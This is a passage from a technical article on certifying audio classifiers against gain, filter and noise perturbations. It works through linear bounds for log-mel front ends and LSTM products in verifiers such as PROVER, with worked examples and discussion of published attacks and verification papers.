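| Filter or echo | 0 to 1 | 296 | 45 | 19 |
| Time warp | 0 to 0.1 | 281 | 0 | 79 |
| Time warp | 0 to 0.2 | 80 | 0 | 280 |
| Time warp | 0 to 0.3 | 19 | 0 | 341 |

The time warps are harder to verify because the extra layers compute a weight for every pair of old and new positions. With 4,000 positions and three ReLU operations per weight, that makes 48 million neurons, compared with about 41,000 for the filter problems. No counterexamples were found, but 700 of the 1,080 warp problems were undecided, so this is weak evidence for Duong and colleagues' interpretation that the warps preserve the structure of the signal.

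They report verifying 78% of 5,508 problems across speech, heart recordings and images, but that figure includes counterexamples as well as proofs, and proofs alone make up 64%.

Having a single parameter also makes it easier for a verifier to split the input range. If the bounds are too loose over the whole range of $z$, the verifier can halve the range and check each part. Ten rounds of halving produce only 1,024 parts, whereas halving every side of a 16,000-dimensional box just once would produce $2^{16000}$. The two existing verifiers that Duong and colleagues used, αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT, can both split inputs this way, and αβ-CROWN solved far more problems when it did.

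Duong and colleagues also tried enclosing the filtered recordings in a box, which limits each sample separately. On the filter and echo problems for speech and heart recordings, the verifier proved 1,483 of 1,944 problems with the one-parameter set and none with the box. It kept finding counterexamples inside the box that no filter in the original set could produce. Duong and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter box may exist, so the comparison may exaggerate the gap. The classifiers had no front end, so the results also don't show how much precision the verifier would lose on squares and logarithms.

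### Gain and filters in log-mel features

For gain, the front end turns out to be harmless, because a change in volume shifts every log-mel feature by the same amount. Multiplying every sample by $g$ multiplies every power by $g^2$, and so also every band energy $E_{k,n}$, for frame $k$ and band $n$, which is a weighted sum of powers:

$$\ln(g^2 E_{k,n}) = \ln E_{k,n} + 2 \ln g.$$

A verifier can therefore skip the front end and use $u = 2 \ln g$ as its only input. For volumes between half and double the original, $u$ lies between −1.39 and 1.39, and this interval represents those volume changes exactly.

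The usual feature box with radius 1.39 contains this line but doesn't require all the features to shift by the same amount. If a neuron in the first layer subtracts one feature from another, the box allows the difference to change by up to 2.77 in either direction. With $u$ as the input, the two shifts cancel, so the verifier computes a constant difference.

A filter that multiplies the energy of band $n$ by $h_n$ in every frame adds $\ln h_n$ to that band throughout the recording. The set then has one input per band:

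$$v_{k,n} = \ln E_{k,n} + c_n, \qquad c_n = \ln h_n.$$

For Park and colleagues' front end, this means 64 inputs, compared with 6,272 for a box around all features. If $h_n$ refers to amplitude instead of energy, the shift is $2 \ln h_n$.

A real filter fits this description only approximately. Each mel band pools several frequencies, so the effect of a filter that boosts some of them more than others depends on the mix of frequencies in the frame. Neighbouring bands overlap, so boosting one usually raises the next, while the formula lets them vary independently. The description also requires the filter's impulse response to be short compared with a frame. An echo that arrives after 100 milliseconds comes from ten frames earlier, so no constant factor per band can describe it, and the verifier has to start from the waveform and bound the squares and logarithms.

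Many front ends also add a small constant $c$ to the energy $E$ before taking the logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. With this floor, the exact formula no longer holds, and gain moves the features along a curve instead of a line. Doubling the amplitude raises the feature by $\ln(4E + c) - \ln(E + c)$, which is close to 1.39 when the energy is far above the floor, 0.92 when $E = c$, and nearly zero in silence.

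Straight lines can bound $\ln(e^u E + c)$ closely because it is convex in $u$. The line between its two endpoints is a sound upper bound, and any tangent is a sound lower bound. With $E = c$ and $u$ between −1.39 and 1.39, the upper line is at most 0.22 above the curve, and splitting the range of $u$ narrows the gap. The same bounds work for each $c_n$ of a filter. Clipping needs separate treatment because a gain that pushes samples past the top of the 16-bit range flattens the peaks, and scaling each band by a factor cannot reproduce that effect.

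### An attack that searches for filters

In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers using perturbations from nearly the same set as the one just described. Their filter is a list of factors $h_n$, one per mel band, each constant over time and between $1 - \varepsilon$ and $1 + \varepsilon$. They present it as a rough model of different microphones and recording conditions.

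The attack adapts projected gradient descent, a standard search method, and starts from the filter that changes nothing. At each step it computes the gradient of the error with respect to each spectrogram entry, adds these gradients over time within each band, and moves the band's factor up or down by a fixed amount according to the sign of the sum. If a factor leaves the allowed range, the attack resets it to the nearest limit.

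This rule, as printed, is not quite the gradient for the factor. By the chain rule, each entry's gradient should also be multiplied by the original spectrogram entry. A search with this correction might find more harmful filters, so the published attack may understate the vulnerability. The filters found by the published attack are still valid counterexamples in feature space.

Dettmer and colleagues tested PaSST, a transformer that takes 128 mel bands as input, and CNN14, a convolutional network that takes 64. Others had pre-trained both on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds. The team trained five copies of each network on each of three datasets: ESC-50, with 50 classes of everyday sounds; Speech Commands, with 35 words; and NSynth, with about 306,000 notes from musical instruments. Training already included random volume changes, time shifts and masking of parts of the spectrogram.

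Accuracy nonetheless fell markedly on all three datasets, even for small $\varepsilon$. The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't list them. The attack beat a random search over the same filters for every combination of model and dataset except CNN14 on NSynth, where the difference was not statistically significant. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the allowed set includes a filter that sets the whole spectrogram to zero, but neither the attack nor the random search found it reliably.

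PaSST models trained on examples altered by the filter attack, one for each $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, all withstood the attack better than the original model. Their accuracy still fell when the attack used a larger $\varepsilon$ than their training had. They also lost a little accuracy on clean recordings, and training took up to ten times as long on the larger datasets. The models trained on ESC-50 remained the most vulnerable, possibly because that dataset leaves only 1,200 clips for training.

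The paper never mentions the logarithm, so it is unclear whether the filter acts before or after it. The comparison with convolution in the time domain suggests before, but the paper also defines the spectrogram as the network's input, and both networks usually take log-mel features. Before the logarithm, multiplying the energy by 1.1 boosts every frame by 0.4 dB. Unlike an ordinary filter, the same factor applied after the logarithm halves an energy of 0.001, leaves an energy of 1 unchanged and doubles an energy of 1,000.

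A verifier can handle this set whether the filter is applied before or after the logarithm, and it needs one input per band in both cases. If the filter is applied before, the features are linear in $c_n = \ln h_n$, apart from the floor. If it is applied after, each feature is a known number times $h_n$. Dettmer and colleagues did not run a verifier and list verification as future work. O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues (2021) had already tuned filters by gradient descent to attack an audio system over the air, although Dettmer and colleagues describe their own work as the first on such filter attacks.

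### Frequency-based sets from image verification

The closest verified counterpart that Dettmer and colleagues cite is for images. In *Robustness to Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, Hanspal, De Palma and Lomuscio (2025) limit how far an image's Fourier coefficients can move. They put an inverse Fourier transform in front of the classifier as extra layers, which turn the coefficients back into pixels, so existing verifiers can process the combined network. The allowed changes range from slow changes in brightness at low frequencies to white noise at high ones. Training that takes the verifier's bounds into account improved verified robustness by up to 50%.

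The construction carries over to waveforms because the inverse transform is linear in one dimension as well. Mains hum at 50 Hz with unknown strength and phase is a cosine and a sine with uncertain coefficients:

$$s'_j = s_j + a \cos(2\pi \cdot 50\, j/16000) + b \sin(2\pi \cdot 50\, j/16000).$$

Modelling the hum takes two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and two more for each overtone. If the hum's strength is limited to $A$, the allowed pairs $(a, b)$ form a disc of radius $A$. A verifier that accepts only a separate range for each parameter has to enclose this disc in a square, whose corners represent hum 41% stronger than the limit. The result is still sound because the square contains the whole disc.

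The precision is harder to keep with most audio classifiers, because they have a nonlinear front end. Hanspal and colleagues' percentages therefore don't predict how many recordings a verifier could certify against hum.

Blur is the image counterpart of an audio filter. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, encode blur from camera shake as a linear layer by convolving a known image with an uncertain kernel. They also split the parameter range, and obtained proofs on benchmarks where the baseline method gave none.

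A real recording may combine a room's echo with faint noise that follows no known pattern. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* treats similar combinations for images. For sound, one can add a small independent change $\delta_j$ to every sample of a structured set, with $|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon$. The set remains linear, but the added changes bring back one input per sample. They can also account for the error in an approximate model. If linear interpolation differs from the true delay by at most $\varepsilon$ at every sample, a certificate for the enlarged set also covers the true delay.

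## Bounding the spectrogram computation

Ryou and colleagues treat the four stages of the front end as extra layers of the network and bound them with DeepPoly, which preserves the relationship between the features and the audio samples. The two matrix stages lose no precision. The square and the logarithm need compatible bounds, because the lower bound on the square must not allow negative inputs to the logarithm.

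### Two matrices and two curves

Take one frame with samples $s_1, \dots, s_N$, window weights $w_j$, pre-emphasis factor $\alpha$ and a transform of size $K$. For frequency number $k$, the front end computes the real part

$$R_k = \sum_j w_j\,(s_j - \alpha s_{j-1}) \cos(2\pi k j/K)$$

and an imaginary part $I_k$, which has $-\sin$ in place of $\cos$. Each sample inside the frame occurs in two terms of the sum, and its total coefficient in $R_k$ is

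$$w_j \cos(2\pi k j/K) - \alpha\, w_{j+1} \cos(2\pi k (j+1)/K).$$

None of these coefficients depends on the recording. Pre-emphasis, windowing and the Fourier transform therefore collapse into a single matrix $M$, with one row for each $R_k$ and each $I_k$. After the squaring stage, a second matrix adds the two squares for each frequency and applies the mel weights $m_{b,k}$. The result is the energy of band $b$, whose logarithm the last stage takes:

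$$E_b = \sum_k m_{b,k}\,(R_k^2 + I_k^2).$$

With Park and colleagues' settings, $M$ has 1,026 rows per frame, so a one-second clip needs bounds for 100,548 squares and 6,272 logarithms.

Both matrix stages are linear, so DeepPoly handles them exactly. In a waveform box, $R_k$ can move from its original value by at most

$$\rho_k = \varepsilon \sum_j |M_{k,j}|,$$

and some waveform in the box reaches that limit, namely the one that moves every sample by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its coefficient's sign. The second matrix has no negative entries. A lower bound on the energy therefore uses only lower bounds on the squares, and an upper bound only upper ones. The matrix adds no error, though it passes on whatever error the squares have introduced.

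This regrouping also keeps the nonlinear stages simple, since each takes one number and returns one number. The verifier must bound each stage's curve with a line above and a line below, which it can compute with a fixed formula instead of an optimisation.

### Bounding a square

Suppose a Fourier sum $x$ lies between $l$ and $u$. The parabola $x^2$ curves upwards, so the chord between its endpoints lies above it:

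$$x^2 \le (l+u)\,x - l u.$$

The gap between the two is $(x-l)(u-x)$, which is never negative on the interval. For the lower bound, the verifier can take the tangent at any point $t$:

$$x^2 \ge 2t\,x - t^2.$$

Here the gap is $(x-t)^2$, so every tangent is sound. The midpoint $t = (l+u)/2$ leaves the smallest area between line and curve, and it gives

$$x^2 \ge (l+u)\,x - \left(\frac{l+u}{2}\right)^2.$$

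The two lines are parallel and lie $(u-l)^2/4$ apart. If the sum can move by $\rho$ either way, the distance is $\rho^2$, so halving the perturbation cuts the distance to a quarter.

A two-sample frame is small enough to check by hand. Let the samples be (0.6, 0.2) and let each move by up to 0.1, with no pre-emphasis or window. The two-point Fourier transform consists of the sum $p$ and the difference $q$ of the samples, with no imaginary parts. Here $p$ lies in [0.6, 1.0] and $q$ in [0.2, 0.6]. The formulas above give

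$$1.6p - 0.64 \le p^2 \le 1.6p - 0.60, \qquad 0.8q - 0.16 \le q^2 \le 0.8q - 0.12.$$

Let a single filter with weight 1 add the two squares into a total power $E$. Replacing $p$ by $s_1 + s_2$ and $q$ by $s_1 - s_2$ gives

$$2.4 s_1 + 0.8 s_2 - 0.80 \;\le\; E \;\le\; 2.4 s_1 + 0.8 s_2 - 0.72.$$

The lower expression has a minimum of 0.48, at the samples (0.5, 0.1), and the upper expression has a maximum of 1.20, at (0.7, 0.3). The true power, $2(s_1^2 + s_2^2)$, ranges from 0.52 to 1.16, so the linear bounds are off by 0.04 at each end.

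Interval arithmetic puts $p^2$ in [0.36, 1.00] and $q^2$ in [0.04, 0.36], and adds these to get [0.40, 1.36]. Reaching the upper limit would require $p$ to be 1.0 and $q$ to be 0.6 at the same time, which is impossible because $p$ reaches 1.0 only if the second sample is 0.3, and $q$ reaches 0.6 only if that sample is 0.1.

### Keeping the lower bound above zero

The midpoint tangent to $x^2$ can fall below zero even when $x^2$ is positive on the whole interval. If $x$ lies in [0.1, 0.5], the tangent is $0.6x - 0.09$, which equals −0.03 at $x = 0.1$, while the square there is 0.01. The tangent at $t$ crosses zero at $t/2$, so on an interval $[l, u]$ with $l > 0$, the midpoint tangent goes negative whenever $u > 3l$.

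Ryou and colleagues therefore add a small threshold $\delta$, set to 0.00001 in their experiments, which also leaves some room for rounding errors. If the midpoint tangent would fall to $\delta$ or below at the end nearest zero, they move the point of contact towards that end until the tangent equals $\delta$ there. For positive $x$ this means solving $2tl - t^2 = \delta$, and the solution closer to the midpoint is

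$$t = l + \sqrt{l^2 - \delta}.$$

In the example, $t$ moves from 0.3 to just under 0.2. The line now equals 0.00001 at $x = 0.1$, but its distance from the curve at $x = 0.5$ grows from 0.04 to 0.09. The formula for negative $x$ is the mirror image. If the interval contains zero or comes within $\sqrt{\delta}$ of it, the square root may not exist, and the lower bound is 0.

One condition in the published formula looks like a misprint. The negative case applies for $u \le -\delta$, but mirroring the positive case would give $u \le -\sqrt{\delta}$. For $u$ between about −0.003 and −0.00001, the printed formula takes the square root of a negative number. The case that returns 0 also covers these values and is sound.

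The guard prevents an undefined logarithm, but the resulting lower bound can still be very loose. If this single square were the whole energy of a band, backsubstitution alone would give a lower bound of 0.00001 on the energy, with a logarithm of −11.5. Squaring the interval directly gives 0.01, with a logarithm of −4.6. Both bounds are sound, so a verifier should compute both and keep the higher one.

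### Bounding a logarithm

The logarithm curves the other way, so the chord and the tangent change places. For an energy $x$ between $l > 0$ and $u$, the chord is the lower bound:

$$\ln x \ge \ln l + \frac{x-l}{u-l}\,\ln\frac{u}{l}.$$

The upper bound is the tangent at the midpoint $m = (l+u)/2$:

$$\ln x \le \frac{x}{m} - 1 + \ln m.$$

The tangent is sound because $\ln z \le z - 1$, with $z = x/m$. A tangent at any other point would also be sound, but the midpoint again leaves the least area.

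Ryou and colleagues describe this upper bound as a line through the curve's midpoint, parallel to the chord, but their formula gives the tangent at the midpoint. For the square, the two lines are the same, because a parabola's tangent at the midpoint is parallel to its chord. For the logarithm, the chord is always steeper than the midpoint tangent, so a line with the chord's slope through that point would run below the curve just to the left and would not be an upper bound.

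In the frame above, the chord on [0.48, 1.20] has slope 1.273 and the tangent at 0.84 has slope 1.190. At an energy of 0.786, the parallel line would lie 0.002 below the true logarithm. This error is tiny, but it reaches 0.50 on an interval from 0.01 to 1. Implementations of the verifier should therefore follow the paper's formula and ignore the sentence next to it.

With the correct lines, the frame's log feature satisfies

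$$1.273E - 1.345 \;\le\; \ln E \;\le\; 1.190E - 1.174.$$

At the lowest energy, 0.48, the lower line gives −0.734, which equals $\ln 0.48$. At the highest energy, 1.20, the upper line gives 0.254, while $\ln 1.20$ is only 0.182. Because the logarithm is increasing, a verifier can take the logarithms of the two energy limits directly, as in the table, and still keep the lines for backsubstitution.

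| Method | Total power | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0.52 to 1.16 | −0.654 to 0.148 |
| Linear bounds | 0.48 to 1.20 | −0.734 to 0.182 |
| Intervals | 0.40 to 1.36 | −0.916 to 0.307 |

The error of both lines depends only on the ratio of the highest possible energy to the lowest, because multiplying every energy by the same factor shifts the curve and the lines by the same amount.

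| Highest energy ÷ lowest | Largest gap below the curve (chord) | Largest gap above the curve (tangent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 2.94 |

The logarithm therefore adds almost no looseness to the bounds when the sound is loud and the perturbation is small. The power of a steady tone with amplitude $100\varepsilon$ can vary by a factor of about 1.05 over the waveform box, compared with a factor of about 20 for a tone with amplitude $2\varepsilon$.

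### What the lines preserve between frames

The table of ranges understates the advantage of linear bounds, because a network combines features. Adding another sample of 0.2 in front of the frame makes the recording (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The first frame holds the first two samples and the second holds the last two. Each frame has the same range of power as before, and both contain the loud middle sample.

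Suppose the network's margin depends on the difference between the two log features, $\ln E_1 - \ln E_2$. The true maximum of this difference is 0.268, but subtracting the interval limits gives 1.224. Even with each feature's exact range, subtraction would give 0.802, because it would combine a middle sample of 0.7 in the first frame with a middle sample of 0.5 in the second.

DeepPoly subtracts the lower line for $\ln E_2$ from the upper line for $\ln E_1$ and substitutes back to the samples:

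$$\ln E_1 - \ln E_2 \le 0.952 s_1 - 0.197 s_2 - 1.018 s_3 + 0.331.$$

The middle sample has coefficients of 2.857 and 3.054 in the linear bounds on $\ln E_1$ and $\ln E_2$, and these almost cancel in the difference $\ln E_1 - \ln E_2$. The resulting upper bound on the difference is 0.417. If the margin were $0.5 - (\ln E_1 - \ln E_2)$, the linear bounds would prove it positive, but exact ranges computed separately for each feature would not.

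In DeepPoly, an interval is a pair of constant expressions, so backsubstitution stops wherever the verifier uses one. If it uses intervals for the logarithm, backsubstitution stops at the features and never reaches the samples. If it uses them only for the square, backsubstitution continues through the logarithm and stops at the squares. Mel bands in the same frame would then still share some squares, but two overlapping frames would share no variables.

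### Near-silent frames

If the first frame is ten times quieter, with samples (0.06, 0.02), and $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.1, the sum of the samples can lie anywhere in [−0.12, 0.28] and the difference anywhere in [−0.16, 0.24]. Both intervals contain zero, and the set does include a completely silent frame. The true power ranges from 0 to 0.08.

The midpoint tangents would give a lower limit of −0.024 for the power, so PROVER's rule replaces both tangents with 0. The chords give an upper limit of 0.12, compared with 0.136 for intervals. On the logarithmic scale, the upper limits are −2.53 for the true range, −2.12 for linear bounds and −2.00 for intervals. None of the three has a finite lower limit. The chord does not exist for $l = 0$ because it has to start at $(l, \ln l)$.

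The threshold $\delta$ doesn't solve this problem, because the lower bound on a square is 0 in exactly the case that causes it. Ryou and colleagues' formulas for the logarithm assume a positive lower limit. A verifier that computes $l = 0$ for some band could still issue a certificate if the network ignored that band or if later layers capped its effect, but a feature with no lower bound will usually prevent a proof.

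A rough calculation shows how quiet a steady tone must be for a perturbation to cancel it. Let $W$ be the sum of the window weights. A tone of amplitude $A$ produces a Fourier coefficient of size about $AW/2$. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ that matches the sign of the cosine at every sample can move that coefficient by about $2\varepsilon W/\pi$, because the average absolute value of a cosine is $2/\pi$. The tone's power can therefore reach zero when $A$ is below about $1.27\varepsilon$.

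Hiss is more vulnerable because its samples have random signs and largely cancel in the Fourier sum, whereas a perturbation can be chosen so that its samples add up. With PROVER's 256-sample frames and a common bell-shaped window, the perturbation can reduce a typical Fourier sum of hiss to zero when the hiss has a root-mean-square level of about $12\varepsilon$. For an $\varepsilon$ of −80 dB, that level is about 58 dB below the recording's peak. Many listeners would not hear background noise that quiet next to the speech, but it supplies all the signal energy in a pause between words.

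A band's lower limit is zero only if every sum that feeds it can reach zero, so wide mel filters, which pool more frequencies, make a zero limit less likely. With evenly spaced filters starting at 0 Hz, the lowest of ten filters on 8 kHz audio pools about nine frequencies from a 256-point transform. The lowest of 64 filters in a front end like Park and colleagues' pools about three. This alone makes a coarse spectrogram easier to verify, even if it reduces accuracy.

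### Flooring the logarithm

The usual remedy is to give the logarithm a floor $c$, either by adding it to the energy or by taking the larger of the two:

$$\ln(E + c) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \ln(\max(E, c)).$$

For the first form, the verifier shifts both energy limits up by $c$ and applies the same chord and tangent. The second form has a corner at $E = c$, and a chord across that corner would not be a sound lower bound. The verifier can instead rewrite $\max(E, c)$ as $c + \max(0, E - c)$, bound that with the usual linear ReLU bounds, and then bound the logarithm as before.

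The size of the floor matters a great deal. For the near-silent frame, where linear bounds put the energy between 0 and 0.12, adding $c$ gives these limits:

| Floor $c$ | Lowest log feature | Highest log feature | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −11.51 | −2.12 | 9.39 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −2.11 | 4.80 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.04 | 2.56 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −1.51 | 0.79 |

A floor of 0.00001 makes the bound finite, but a network would have to tolerate a change of 9.39 in this feature. With a floor of 0.1, the quiet frame is no more uncertain than the loud one, but the difference in log energy between the original loud and quiet frames falls from 4.61 without a floor to 2.12. A classifier that relies on faint consonants could lose accuracy, and measuring that loss requires retraining it.

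The floor has to be part of the classifier. If a programmer adds it only to the verifier, the proof applies to a different function from the one that labels recordings, and it doesn't cover how the original classifier handles a silent frame.

General-purpose optimisation programs have the same difficulty. Couenne, an optimiser from the open-source project COIN-OR, also bounds a logarithm by a chord below and a tangent above. It omits the chord if the argument's lower limit is too close to zero, which is sound but leaves the logarithm without a lower bound. SCIP, an optimiser from the Berlin research institute ZIB, keeps the logarithm's argument at least a minimum distance from zero. This is reasonable in an optimiser, because a problem containing $\ln x$ already requires $x$ to be positive, but it would be wrong in a verifier, because a microphone can deliver a frame of zeros.

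### Losses that remain

Even in loud frames, PROVER's bounds lose something by treating $R_k^2$ and $I_k^2$ separately. Within the waveform box, the pair $(R_k, I_k)$ moves over an area that is roughly a disc of radius $\rho$. If the pair starts at distance $|X|$ from zero, the highest power it can reach is about

$$(|X| + \rho)^2 = |X|^2 + 2\rho|X| + \rho^2.$$

After backsubstitution, the two chords sum to $|X|^2 + 2\rho|X| + 2\rho^2$, which exceeds the true maximum by $\rho^2$. Interval bounds enclose the disc in a square and use the corner farthest from the origin. When $R_k$ and $I_k$ are equal, the interval upper bound is too high by about $0.83\rho|X| + \rho^2$. If $|X|$ is also $100\rho$, the linear bounds overstate the maximum increase in power by about 0.5%, and the interval bounds overstate it by about 42%.

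This advantage disappears when the audio is silent. If both sums start at zero, the chords are horizontal and so don't depend on the samples. The true maximum power is $\rho^2$, but both methods give $2\rho^2$, which makes the bound on its logarithm 0.69 too high. Bounding the two sums jointly could avoid this error, but the bound would no longer be a formula in one variable.

Bounding the squares separately can also give a lower bound of zero power when no waveform in the box has zero power. For a frame with samples (0.15, 0) and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two Fourier sums are the sum and difference of the samples, and both lie in [−0.05, 0.35]. PROVER's rule therefore gives each square, and so the total power, a lower bound of 0. But the first sample is always at least 0.05, so the two Fourier sums cannot both be zero. The true power is at least 0.005, and its logarithm is at least −5.30.

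A different pair of tangents would have found this limit. With both points of contact at 0.05, the two lines add up to

$$0.1p - 0.0025 + 0.1q - 0.0025 = 0.2 s_1 - 0.005,$$

and the smallest value is exactly 0.005. Each line on its own dips below zero, which PROVER's rule forbids. The rule is stricter than it needs to be, because the logarithm receives only their sum.

Since every tangent is sound, a verifier could search for the value of $t$ that works best for the final proof. auto_LiRPA, a library that derives DeepPoly-style linear bounds for PyTorch networks, offers optimised bounds of this general kind. Users define only the forward computation, and the library traverses it to derive the bounds. The four stages form such a computation, but an optimiser for this front end would have to keep every band's energy above zero during the search. It would also have to choose up to 100,548 points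 of contact for each clip.

### Intervals against lines on spoken digits

Ryou and colleagues measured how much the linear bounds contribute. They replaced the bounds for the square and the logarithm with intervals and left the rest of the verifier unchanged. They ran PROVER (LP), the simpler of their two variants, which gives each LSTM operation a single pair of bounds, on 100 correctly classified recordings of spoken digits.

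| Perturbation level | Certified with linear bounds | Certified with intervals |
|---|---|---|
| −90 dB | 86% | 61% |
| −80 dB | 70% | 20% |

At −80 dB, at least 50 of the 100 recordings were certified with linear front-end bounds but not with intervals. The bounds alone caused this difference, since the classifier and its true robustness were the same in both cases. Linear bounds also certified more recordings at −80 dB than intervals did at −90 dB, although the perturbation at −80 dB was about three times as large.

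The growing gap fits the mechanism, since intervals ignore the shared samples at any perturbation size, but this does more harm when the LSTM has to process wider feature ranges. The experiment doesn't show whether the square or the logarithm matters more, because it replaced both at once. It also omits PROVER's stronger variant, which tunes its LSTM bounds for each recording and might have recovered some of the lost proofs. These digits are a mild test of the silence problem because the front end uses ten wide mel bands, so the percentages may not carry over to one with 64.

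Loose bounds inside the network may account for some of the 30% that PROVER (LP) failed to certify at −80 dB even with linear front-end bounds, and later work has concentrated on these network bounds. In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose new bounds for the products inside the LSTM and include the same digit dataset in their evaluation.

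## Bounding a recurrent network

After bounding the front end's output, the verifier must propagate those bounds through the network. DeepPoly can already handle the fully connected ReLU layer at the start of PROVER's speech classifiers. The LSTM layers that follow pose a new problem because they multiply uncertain quantities by one another at every frame.

### Four gates and three products

An LSTM carries two lists of numbers from frame to frame, the cell state $c_t$, which is its memory, and the hidden state $h_t$, which it passes on to the next layer. At frame $t$ it joins the new features $x_t$ to the previous hidden state and computes four linear combinations:

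$$\hat f_t = W_f[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_f, \qquad \hat i_t = W_i[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_i,$$

$$\hat o_t = W_o[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_o, \qquad \hat g_t = W_g[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_g.$$

It then updates both states, multiplying entry by entry:

$$c_t = \sigma(\hat f_t)\, c_{t-1} + \sigma(\hat i_t)\tanh(\hat g_t), \qquad h_t = \sigma(\hat o_t)\tanh(c_t).$$

The sigmoid $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$ lies between 0 and 1, so multiplying a value by it keeps a fraction of that value. The forget gate $\sigma(\hat f_t)$ sets how much of the old memory a unit keeps, the input gate $\sigma(\hat i_t)$ how much new information it adds, and the output gate $\sigma(\hat o_t)$ how much of the memory it passes to the hidden state. Each unit computes three of these products per frame, so a layer of 32 units that reads seven frames computes 672. Each product has the form $\sigma(x)\,y$ or $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$.

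The square and the logarithm can each be bounded by a chord on one side and a tangent on the other because their curves bend only one way. A product bends both ways. If $x$ and $y$ move together from zero, $xy$ grows like $x^2$, and if they move in opposite directions, it falls like $-x^2$. A tangent plane therefore lies above the surface in some directions and below it in others, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. For $\sigma(x)\,y$, this happens at every point. Ryou and colleagues show that the determinant of its matrix of second derivatives is $-(\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x)))^2$, which is always negative, so the surface is saddle-shaped everywhere.

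How much precision a product costs depends on the uncertainty of both factors. Write $x = m_x + d_x$ and $y = m_y + d_y$, where $m_x$ and $m_y$ are the midpoints of the two ranges. Then

$$xy = m_y x + m_x y - m_x m_y + d_x d_y.$$

Everything except the last term is linear. If $x$ can move by at most $r_x$ from its midpoint and $y$ by at most $r_y$, the last term lies between $-r_x r_y$ and $r_x r_y$. This interval is small when both ranges are narrow and grows fast when both widen.

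In an LSTM, the ranges widen from frame to frame. An error in $c_t$ passes through the forget gate into $c_{t+1}$, where a new error adds to it. With a forget gate fixed at 0.9 and the same new error $e$ at every frame, the total would be $5.2e$ after seven frames and $7.9e$ after fifteen, and it would level off at $10e$. But $e$ doesn't stay the same, because the hidden state feeds all four linear combinations of the next frame. Wider ranges in one frame therefore mean wider factors, and a larger $r_x r_y$, in the next.

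### Fitting a plane, then moving it

PROVER encloses each product between two planes. Backsubstitution first supplies an interval for $x$ and one for $y$, which together form a rectangle $B$. Over this rectangle the lower plane $Ax + By + C$ should stay below the product $p(x, y)$ and leave as little volume as possible between the two. The best plane has no known formula, so the verifier approximates it:

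1. It draws 100 random points in the rectangle and computes the product at each.
2. It solves a linear program for the $A$, $B$ and $C$ that make the total gap at these points smallest while keeping the plane at or below the product at every one of them. With only three unknowns, this is quick.
3. It computes the worst violation anywhere in the rectangle and lowers the plane by that amount.

The plane from step 2 may be unsound, since it can rise above the surface between the sampled points. Step 3 computes

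$$\Delta = \min_{(x,y) \in B} \big[\, p(x,y) - (Ax + By + C) \,\big]$$

and replaces $C$ by $C + \Delta$. The fitted plane touches the surface at one or more sampled points, so $\Delta$ is zero or negative. By the definition of a minimum, $p(x,y) - (Ax + By + C) \ge \Delta$ at every point of the rectangle, and moving the plane to the other side gives

$$p(x,y) \ge Ax + By + C + \Delta.$$

This completes the soundness proof, which does not depend on how step 2 found $A$, $B$ and $C$. Unlucky samples can therefore make the plane loose but not unsound. An error in $\Delta$ could make the plane unsound, so PROVER does not estimate $\Delta$ by drawing more samples.

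It computes $\Delta$ exactly by calculus. The gap is a smooth function on a rectangle, so its minimum lies at a stationary point inside, at a point on an edge where the slope along the edge is zero, or at a corner. For $\sigma(x)\,y$ most of these drop out. The saddle shape rules out a minimum inside, and where $x$ is fixed the gap is linear in $y$, so only the corners count. On an edge where $y$ is fixed, the value $s = \sigma(x)$ has to satisfy

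$$s(1-s) = A/y,$$

a quadratic equation. For $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ there can be stationary points inside, and eliminating $y$ leaves one equation of the fourth degree:

$$s^4 - (2+B)s^3 + (1+2B)s^2 - Bs - A^2 = 0.$$

Here $B$ is the plane's coefficient. In both cases the verifier evaluates the gap at a handful of points and takes the smallest value.

The shift matters, for example, when bounding $\sigma(x)\,y$ with $x$ in [0, 2] and $y$ in [−1, 1] using only the four corners as sample points. One best-fitting lower plane is $-0.19x + 0.5y$, which touches three corners and passes below the fourth. But along the edge $y = -1$, the plane lies above the product between the corners. The quadratic gives $s = 0.744$, so $x = 1.07$, where the product is −0.744 and the plane is at −0.703. The verifier therefore has to lower the plane by 0.041.

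*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, by Balunović, Baader and colleagues, introduced sampling, fitting and shifting to bound the brightness of a pixel as an image rotates. No closed formula gives the most that this brightness can violate the fitted line, so the verifier searches for it by splitting the range of angles, stops within a tolerance, and adds the tolerance to the shift. In the paper's running example, five sampled angles give the lower line $1.07 - 0.9\varphi$, the search finds a violation of 0.08, and a tolerance of 0.02 lowers the line to $0.97 - 0.9\varphi$. PROVER does not need this search, which helps when there are hundreds or thousands of products to bound.

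Both papers prove that, as the number of samples grows, the fitted plane approaches the plane with the least volume under one product (up to the tolerance, for the rotated images). The proofs don't establish whether that plane also gives the best bound on the final scores.

### Mixing planes for the property at hand

The planes that minimize volume are often not the best ones for the proof. Minimizing volume gives equal weight to every point of the rectangle, but a proof fails at the inputs where the margin between the labels is smallest, and a plane that fits well on average can fit badly there. Ryou and colleagues therefore built a second variant, PROVER (OPT), that chooses its planes based on the final margin.

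For each product and each side, PROVER (OPT) computes five candidate planes. One comes from samples over the whole rectangle. The other four come from samples in the triangles that result from cutting the rectangle along one diagonal or the other, so each candidate favours a different region. All five have to be sound over the whole rectangle, wherever their samples came from. The verifier then uses a weighted average of the candidates $L_0, \dots, L_4$:

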